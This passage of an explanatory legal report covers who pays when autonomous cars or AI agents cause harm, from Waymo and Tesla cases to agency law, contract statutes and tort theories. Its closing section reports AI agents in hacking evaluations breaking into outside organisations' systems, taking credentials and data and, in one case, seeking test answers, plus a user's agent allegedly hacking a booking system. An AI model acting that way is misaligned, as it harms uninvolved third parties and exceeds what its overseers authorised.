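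More recent claims raise less obvious questions about what a driverless taxi should do. Jenifer Hanki was riding in a marked San Francisco bike lane in February 2025 when a passenger in a stopped Waymo opened a door into her path. She alleges that a second Waymo had entered the lane and left her no room to escape. She also claims that the first car had stopped in a no-stopping area and failed to warn the passenger (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1537*, 2026). Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), the firm that filed her suit, argues that Waymo owed her a duty of care as the owner and operator of the vehicles. She is seeking punitive damages and compensation for brain, spinal and soft-tissue injuries.

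Hanki's allegations are unproven, and Waymo may argue that the passenger was to blame. But a human taxi driver would be expected to stop somewhere safe and perhaps to warn a passenger about cyclists. If the driving system takes over the driver's job, a court will have to decide whether that job includes looking after passengers as they get out.

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Waymo said its own model showed that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. If that estimate is right, a test based on a careful human driver would favour Waymo, although a claimant could ask why the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour outside a school. Under Germany's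 rule, the child's family would not have to argue about the human comparison or the car's speed. NHTSA opened an investigation within days, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), but the agency looks for safety defects and does not award damages.

The settlements compensated some victims quickly, but they bind only the parties and set no precedent. They do not establish whether software can be negligent, whether a court should compare it with a person or another system, or how to divide damages when a human driver contributed to the crash. The sums are poor evidence of how strong the claims were, because a company may pay extra to avoid publicity or to keep its internal documents out of a trial.

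### Driver assistance and the verdict against Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the human remains the driver. For years this was the company's most successful defence. Tesla won two California trials in 2023. Carrier Management (2023) reported that one was the first American trial over a death blamed on Autopilot. Tesla settled other cases before they reached a jury, including one brought by the family of Walter Huang, who died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in 2018. The family argued that Tesla's marketing led drivers to believe they could stop paying attention. Fortune (2024) reported that Huang had apparently been playing a game on his phone, and that Tesla settled the day before the trial was due to start.

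*Benavides v. Tesla* differed from earlier cases because the victim was for the first time a third party, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes. A driver who ignores the warnings and gets hurt is at least partly responsible for the injury, but Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked car.

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator to go 62 miles per hour, above the 45 that Autopilot allowed on that road. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, drove through a stop sign and hit the parked car, which struck the couple. Benavides died and Angulo was badly injured. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment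 and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the Tesla detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian but did not sound an alert or brake for them.

The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee was careless. They argued that Tesla's design had made his carelessness more likely and more dangerous, in three main ways:

- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this.
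- The system did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, but he could restore it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive.
- The car did not brake automatically for a hazard outside its lane.

Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. She dismissed a claim for defective manufacture and another that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. The misrepresentation claim failed because there was no evidence that Benavides or Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders will often have trouble showing such reliance, since companies make their promises to customers.

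Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a manufacturer may be liable if its design encouraged a foreseeable mistake. The plaintiffs could also cite a practical alternative for the first of their three complaints. Their experts said that General Motors had already limited Super Cruise to suitable roads by 2019.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Compensatory damages totaled $129 million (Hoodline, 2026), of which $70 million was for Angulo, according to Tesla's motion for a new trial (Tesla, 2025). Tesla has to pay only 33% of these damages, which is $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate (Insurance Journal, 2026). The other $86.4 million was the share of McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. If the settlement was for less, they cannot collect the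 difference from Tesla. The strict liability claim therefore did not make the manufacturer responsible for the whole loss.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Florida allows such damages against a car manufacturer only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter. After an earlier crash, federal investigators had recommended limiting systems like Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla had not done so, although the technology existed, and Bloom thought a jury could find that reckless enough. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in February 2025, on evidence Bloom considered weaker.

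Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

The appeal could change the damages substantially, even if Tesla remains liable. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla told the trial court that the Constitution doesn't allow punitive damages to exceed compensatory damages. The table shows the approximate results under each limit if the compensatory award stays the same and the limits apply to Tesla's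 share of it.

| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's compensatory share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's compensatory share | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | Nothing | $43 million |
| Tesla not liable | Nothing | Nothing |

The limit also depends on which amount is tripled. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, and a limit that high would not reduce the award.

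The business groups object mainly to liability itself. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that manufacturers will hesitate to introduce safety features if juries can punish them for not adding more. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for objects that aren't there and be hit from behind. That is a reasonable argument about automatic braking, but it is less convincing about restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, which would not have required the car to recognise anything in front of it.

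The *Benavides* verdict seems to have encouraged settlements, although Tesla had settled similar cases before it, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made. Tesla settled a case over a teenager's death in September 2025, about a month before trial, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). In 2026 it settled with the daughter of Johna Story, a 71-year-old pedestrian who died in a 2023 crash. The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit* reports that the car was using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also requires a human to watch the road. Electrek describes a further settlement that September, after a judge had allowed claims based on public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. The terms of all three settlements are secret.

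A newer case may test how far the verdict reaches. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman has sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In the earlier case, McGee had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20%, and some of Autopilot's functions remained active. Tesla therefore has a stronger argument in Texas that the driver alone caused the crash.

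### What the insurance claims show

In December 2024, employees of Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel. They compared Waymo's claims with those against privately insured human drivers in the same areas, using Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
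|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Both injury claims were still open, so Waymo might not have had to pay either of them. Waymo also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

Two claims are a small basis for a percentage. Assuming the human figure is exact, a standard 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. The true reduction in injury claims could then be anywhere from 72% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

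Insurance claims are useful evidence about liability because they leave out many crashes for which nobody blames the insured car. If a human driver hits a stationary Waymo from behind, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer. But the number of claims also depends on the law. In the United States, a pedestrian who cannot prove negligence or a defect may never file a claim. The same cars, driving just as safely, might therefore face more claims in Germany, where an injured pedestrian can claim without proving either.

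Crash studies avoid this problem by counting collisions regardless of who caused them. In 2025 Waymo researchers published a study comparing crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles, mainly with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, with a 95% interval of 39% to 99%. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, were similar. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about 0.7 in 56.7 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison of deaths alone.

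None of this evidence applies to driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which a driver must supervise, or to robotaxis from companies other than Waymo. In 2024 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, examined partly automated Nissan and BMW cars and found little sign that the automation prevented more crashes than ordinary safety features alone.

Waymo's record may not apply to its freeway driving, because the 2025 comparison covered only ordinary streets. In 2026 the company recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some of them drove through construction zones at speed. That November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports.

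The figures also don't establish who ought to be liable. A manufacturer could argue that makers of such safe cars should be liable only for negligence, and a victim could answer that this safety makes strict liability affordable. If each injury claim costs $100,000, Waymo's two claims amount to 0.8 cents per mile, compared with about 10 cents for human drivers. If strict liability made Waymo pay five times as many claims, the cost would rise to 4 cents, or to about 14 cents at the upper end of the confidence interval. The data suggest that strict liability would probably not make these taxis more expensive to insure than human drivers are now, but they do not show that it would be fairer or make the cars safer.

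They also don't help much in deciding whether the keeper or the manufacturer should be liable. Waymo develops the driving system, runs the fleet and handles the claims, so its costs fall largely on the same company under either rule. The choice would matter more if private owners bought the cars.

### Manufacturers' promises

Axios' *A brave new world* reported in the late 2010s that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had said they would accept full liability for accidents while their cars were in autonomous mode. Google's project later became Waymo, which would be the obvious defendant even without the promise because it runs its own taxis. The promise matters more from Volvo or Mercedes, whose customers own their cars and might otherwise have to pay first.

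However, a public statement like this is not necessarily a contract, and an injured pedestrian is not the manufacturer's customer. To rely on it, the pedestrian or the owner's insurer would want written terms stating whether the manufacturer pays without proof of a defect, what happens if the owner has missed an update, and who is liable during a handover. Without those terms, "full liability" could mean only that the manufacturer will pay when the law already requires it to. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD made a narrower commitment to cover losses from accidents during automatic parking in China. That promise is much cheaper to keep because parking accidents happen at low speed and seldom injure anyone seriously.

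## Is a principal answerable for what its software agent does?

Someone who sends an AI agent to buy stock, negotiate a price or change files is more like an employer giving a worker a job than a passenger in a driverless taxi. The passenger chooses a destination but has no say in how the car drives, and nobody expects the passenger to pay if it hits a cyclist. A contract made by an AI agent usually binds the person or firm that used it. It is less certain whether that person or firm is liable when the agent harms an outsider, because employers are vicariously liable only for torts their employees commit, and it is doubtful whether software can commit one.

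### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose the owner of a lighting shop tells a human buyer on her staff to order 100 lamps at $20 each, and the buyer orders 1,000. The owner meant to spend $2,000, but the supplier wants $20,000.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. The buyer had actual authority to order 100 lamps. An agent has *apparent authority* when the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may make the deal. If the owner had told the supplier that the buyer handled all her orders, she would have to pay for 1,000 lamps but could claim her loss from the buyer for disobeying her. If the supplier knew that the buyer could order no more than 200 lamps at a time, the owner would not have to pay. If the buyer alone had misled the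 supplier, the supplier could usually claim compensation from the buyer.

A human buyer can therefore end up bearing the loss, but an AI agent cannot, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. If software orders the 1,000 lamps, the loss must fall on the shop owner, the supplier or the company that provided the software.

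### Contracts made by software

American legislators decided long ago that a contract can be valid even if no human looked at it. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's blog post *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with a program, for example by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase. The term "electronic agent" is misleading, since UETA's official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

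Section 14 establishes that software can make a contract, but not whether the shop owner has to pay for 1,000 lamps. According to *Automated transaction* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, the law that otherwise applies to the contract determines its terms. American courts are much more willing to let a party cancel a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. This rule does not fit this case well, because judges developed it for people who misunderstood what they were agreeing to, and the owner did not know she was agreeing to anything.

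The United Nations commission on trade law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected or the person did not know about the individual steps. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

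The shop owner used the agent to buy lamps, so its order for 1,000 counts as hers. But under Article 8, which countries can choose not to adopt, the supplier cannot rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

Both conditions matter. If the supplier often sells 1,000 lamps to a single shop, it has no reason to suspect a mistake, and she has to pay. If she has ordered exactly 100 lamps every month for three years, the supplier probably ought to have asked. Even then, she may have to pay if the agent made the same mistake last month, because she could have expected it to happen again.

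| Who placed the order, and under which rules | The supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake | The supplier should have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Human buyer | The owner pays if the buyer had apparent authority | The owner does not pay |
| AI agent, UETA and American contract law | The owner probably pays | The owner can probably cancel |
| AI agent, Model Law without Article 8 | The owner pays, unless national law on mistakes helps her | The result depends on national law on mistakes |
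| AI agent, Model Law with Article 8 | The owner pays | The owner does not pay, unless she could have expected the error |

The table assumes that a person at the supplier could have noticed. If the supplier also uses software, a court has to decide what the supplier "knew" when only its program processed the order. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which courts would have determined a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges. A court might ask whether the supplier should have set its system to flag an order ten times the usual size.

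*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he could not afford it, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. No court ruled on the deal. Under the Model Law, it would have been attributed to him unless the applicable version included Article 8 and the organisers should have realised that he had not expected the deal.

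Yao argues that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment, and that the agent's provider may be liable if it set no spending cap and did not require confirmation. This argument is stronger against the provider than against the other party to the deal, who could not see Heyneman's instructions. The Model Law does not affect such a claim against the provider, but the provider's contract terms may limit it.

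### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is often cited as proof that companies are bound by their software's statements. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page on the website said that the airline did not give these refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

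The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The decision covers less than its reputation suggests. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, so the tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot could change the terms of the contract. It found that the airline itself had been careless, so it did not need to consider whether a company is liable for software it has supervised properly. Moffatt was a customer who relied on the airline's website, but an outsider harmed by an AI agent may never have dealt with the company that used it. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

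### When there may be no tort to pass on

Suppose a property company buys an AI agent from a software firm and tells the agent to cut a building's heating costs. On a freezing night, the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat. A pipe bursts and floods the bookshop below, causing $40,000 of damage. The bookshop has no contract with the property company.

If a human caretaker had done this, the bookshop would rely on the employer's vicarious liability, which American lawyers call *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). It covers torts within the scope of the job, which normally includes doing the job badly but probably not flooding the shop during a private party in the flat.

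With software in the caretaker's place, the bookshop runs into an obstacle:

1. The property company answers for a tort by its agent, so the bookshop has to show that the agent committed one.
2. A tort requires the breach of a legal duty, in this case the duty to take reasonable care.
3. Only legal persons owe such duties. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that AI is property under current law and has neither rights nor duties.
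4. The agent therefore breached no duty and committed no tort, and the property company has nothing to answer for.

The bookshop can still sue the property company for its own negligence, perhaps for letting the agent turn the heating off completely in winter. But if the company chose a reputable agent, tested it and set limits that seemed sensible, this claim may fail. The company would then owe nothing for conduct that would have cost it $40,000 if an employee had been responsible. The bookshop might have a product liability claim against the software firm, but it would have to prove a defect.

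### Ways around the obstacle

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the human principal should be strictly liable, much as an employer is for an employee. Lior calls AI agents "judgment-proof", the legal term for defendants who cannot pay what they owe. Lior also argues that under any other analogy for AI, the claim still ends with a human who controls it, so the law might as well treat that human as a principal. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the agent, while the victim can do little to avoid the harm.

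These are good economic reasons for strict liability, but the analogy with employees supports only part of it. If the pipe had burst even though the heating was at a sensible temperature, a human caretaker would have committed no tort and the employer would owe the bookshop nothing. If Lior's rule covers that case too, a firm would face heavier liability for using software than for employing people, which is the distortion that worries Abbott. The principal may also be hard to identify, because the property company set the task but the software firm may control how the agent carries it out.

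Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would judge AI agents by objective standards, which measure conduct regardless of what anyone intended. They argue that courts consider a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. For example, in the United States, someone who makes a false claim about a politician is liable only if they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true, because a stricter rule might make people afraid to speak. A program has no such freedom to protect. If a legal rule requires intent, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

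They also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. On that principle, the property company should be liable whenever it would have been liable for a human caretaker who did the same thing. But elsewhere they turn the standard for the agent into a duty on people to design, train and supervise it reasonably, and then the bookshop again has to show that a person was careless. The two versions lead to different results when the agent behaved badly although everyone behind it was careful, which is when vicarious liability is most useful to a victim.

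*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should have legal duties but no rights. The main purpose is safety, because developers would design agents to refuse illegal instructions. But a duty would also supply the missing step in the bookshop's claim, because the agent itself could then commit a tort and the property company would be liable for it.

A simpler alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and gives several reasons to prefer real duties. An agent may copy itself or deal with hundreds of people at once, which a judge can hardly compare with anything a person could do. The fiction also fails for laws written only for AI, which no human could break. Finally, respondeat superior requires an actual tort, not one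 that a human would hypothetically have committed.

The institute acknowledges, however, that a further change in the law could extend the fiction to respondeat superior. British law already uses a similar fiction when it counts an automated car's behaviour as its insurer's fault. A legislature could make a principal liable for an AI agent's conduct whenever the principal would have been liable for the same conduct by an employee. That rule would cover the bookshop's case, since a caretaker could have turned off the heating.

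Torts that require intent, such as fraud, are harder. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Mukherjee and Chang would use the way the system pursues goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safety features as evidence of care. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the agents that did it cannot be sued. Mukherjee and Chang would trace the copying back through the agents to the choices of users, deployers and developers.

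### Contractor or employee?

Yao relies on existing doctrines and asks how far the harmful step departed from the task a person authorised. If a person controls the software step by step, it is a tool, and the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products apply. If a person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose carelessness the client is usually not liable for. The developer or deployer would then be liable if it had let the agent take risky steps without safeguards. If the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so substantial that the employer is not liable. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

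The main evidence would be the agent's log of instructions and actions. In the bookshop's case, it would show that the agent turned off the heating as a means of cutting the bill, so the contractor rule would apply. The software firm might have to pay because its product didn't ask for confirmation before taking a step that could harm a neighbour. The property company might share the loss if it had knowingly switched such confirmations off. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or incomplete, since the likely defendant often controls them.

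This approach could give users a reason to supervise their agents less. A property company that gave vague instructions and never checked the results would look more like a contractor's client than one that supervised each step, and so would be less likely to be held liable. An employer normally cannot escape liability by leaving an employee unsupervised, because liability depends largely on whether the employer had the right to control the work. The comparison with a frolic is also weak, because an employee on a frolic is pursuing private interests, and an agent that misunderstands its task has none.

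### Animals, children and tools

Other analogies also lead to different results. The table applies them to the flooded bookshop, mainly under American law.

| The agent is treated like | Who pays the bookshop | What the bookshop must prove |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | The property company | That a careful caretaker would have left the heating on |
| An independent contractor | Normally the contractor alone; in Yao's version, the developer or deployer | Carelessness by the contractor; in Yao's version, usually a lack of safeguards |
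| A pet | The property company, as keeper | That the company was careless, or knew the agent had dangerous habits |
| A wild animal | The property company, as keeper | That the agent caused the flood |
| A child | The property company, as parent | Usually that the company supervised the agent carelessly |
| A tool | The property company or the software firm | Careless use by the company, or a defect |

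An advantage of the animal analogy is that nobody needs to ask whether the animal committed a tort. The victim claims from the owner or keeper, as Mukherjee and Chang note. But liability depends on the kind of animal. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) refers simply to strict liability for owned animals, although in American common law it mainly covers wild animals, straying livestock and pets with known dangerous tendencies. Some states are stricter about dog bites. Knowledge of a dangerous tendency would also spread differently with software. If one copy of an agent has flooded a building, every keeper of an identical copy who hears about it has reason to worry, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs.

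Comparing an agent to a child makes sense insofar as both learn and do unexpected things. In most of the United States, parents are liable mainly for their own careless supervision, though many states also make them pay limited sums for damage that a child causes deliberately. In France, parents can be liable without fault. But unlike an agent, a child can owe compensation personally and may one day earn the money to pay it. A firm also chooses to use an agent for profit, which is a stronger reason to make the firm pay than any that applies to a parent.

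Treating the agent as a tool requires the least change to the law. Herbosch argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that existing rules need only targeted changes. One such change would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If the agent had never learned that unheated pipes freeze, the bookshop might then win against the software firm without proposing a better design. But the property company would still owe nothing unless it had been careless.

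The employee analogy fits the bookshop's case best, because it compares the agent with the person it replaced. It helps less when no person could have done the work, or when a private user with little money or expertise sets the task. Someone who asks a consumer app to book a flight is a principal in the everyday sense, but has much less control over the app than an employer has over staff.

### Could the bookshop sue the agent itself?

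In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not propose it. By October 2020 the Parliament was recommending that lawmakers start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. According to Mukherjee and Chang, Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule out legal personality for AI.

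The main practical objection is that a person without assets cannot pay damages. If the property company gave its agent $5,000 and the agent alone were liable, the bookshop would recover an eighth of its loss. The company would be better protected than before, much as shareholders are protected from a corporation's debts. Roman law had a similar arrangement for enslaved people, who could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master who had ordered a transaction owed the full debt, but otherwise might owe no more than the fund was worth.

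Legislators could require every agent to have enough capital or insurance. But it would then be the capital or insurance that protected the bookshop, and legislators could require the property company to have it without making the agent a legal person. Personhood might still help if nobody could identify who was behind an agent, provided someone had funded or insured it in advance.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood for AI agents is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more. Supporters of personhood often point out that corporations are legal persons too. Rajagopalan replies that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have all acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace, whereas an AI agent may act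 with no identifiable human in that role. Gervais and Nay likewise think that attributing an agent's conduct to people achieves the practical aims of personhood without granting it.

Alexander and colleagues take the idea more seriously for future systems. They accept that courts may be able to handle today's liability cases while the law treats AI as an object, but they expect this classification to produce increasingly inconsistent rulings as systems become more autonomous and humanlike. Vladeck also distinguishes today's machines, which are instruments of people and companies, from fully autonomous ones, which may need different rules. Neither argument identifies a defendant with the money to compensate the bookshop.

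### California's AB 316 and the Workday case

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which has applied since January 2026. If the flood had happened in California, neither the property company nor the software firm could avoid liability simply because the agent had made the decision.

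However, the law does not make either of them liable. The bookshop still has to prove negligence, a defect or another ground for its claim. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. A careful property company could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen this agent turning the heating off. Courts will have to distinguish that permitted argument from the prohibited one, although the two may sound much the same. Yao notes that the law leaves open how to divide responsibility between user and developer. Several pending bills would go further.

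In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied agency law to a software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening tools, and says he was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated.

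The agent in this case is Workday, a company that owes legal duties and can pay damages, so the court did not have to decide whether software can commit a wrong. The ruling also depends on how American anti-discrimination statutes define an employer, which limits its use in ordinary accident claims. The bookshop could not rely on those statutes against the software firm, and would still have to show that the firm was negligent or sold a defective product.

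## Who can be made to pay today when an AI agent harms a stranger?

In the United States, a company whose AI agent harms a stranger may have to pay if it was careless, but often only for injury or physical damage. Most of the known victims in 2026 lost other things, such as staff time, confidential data or a place in a fitness class. Federal hacking law covers the cost of dealing with a break-in, but the victim has to prove that the defendant intended the access. Some losses are therefore covered by neither negligence law nor hacking law.

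### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran on models made by OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they downloaded four private code repositories and obtained login credentials and some internal data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* quotes OpenAI's statement that no human directed these actions. OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and user, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

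Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three organisations whose systems Claude had entered since April. At one, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It also stole credentials from a security company and broke into a third company's application. Anthropic had set the task and mistakenly told Claude that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

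OpenAI's models also entered Australian government websites in June, and the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that one agent got into a government portal while researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the portal held Medicare data, but the agents did not reach individual medical records. Officials learned of the breach almost three months later. In October OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

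In all these cases a developer had set the task, but Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a case where an ordinary user set it. He asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class in Australia, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, is mostly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue for compensation, normally if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data counts towards that sum, and so does revenue lost while a service is down. A company like Hugging Face would expect to have these losses. If the fitness class case had happened in the United States, the losses of the person who lost a place would be far below $5,000.

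The main obstacle to a CFAA claim is intent. The defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, although under some provisions the resulting damage can be accidental. OpenAI's staff did not ask the agents to enter Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, for this reason, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not expect a CFAA charge under the present statute. Bailey was discussing prosecutions. A victim who sues faces a lower standard of proof but must still prove that the defendant violated the statute.

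Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it did not know. Kajunju argues that after several incidents, letting it happen again is at least "knowing".

But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from intending a particular break-in. American tort law treats a result as intended if the defendant was substantially certain that it would follow. Anthropic found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so harm was very unlikely in any single run but almost certain over the whole series. Courts have generally not treated certainty of this kind as intent. A railway knows that its trains will eventually hit someone, but that doesn't mean it intends the accidents. Kajunju's argument better supports a finding that a company was negligent.

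A victim could also point to the agents' recorded reasoning as evidence of what they "knew". Some of the OpenAI agents described their conduct there as "out of scope and unethical", according to a legal complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A court could attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but there is no settled rule for attributing a program's reasoning to anyone, for much the same reason that *respondeat superior* does not obviously apply to software.

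A victim also cannot use the CFAA to sue over a badly built agent, because the statute expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software.

### A test case in California

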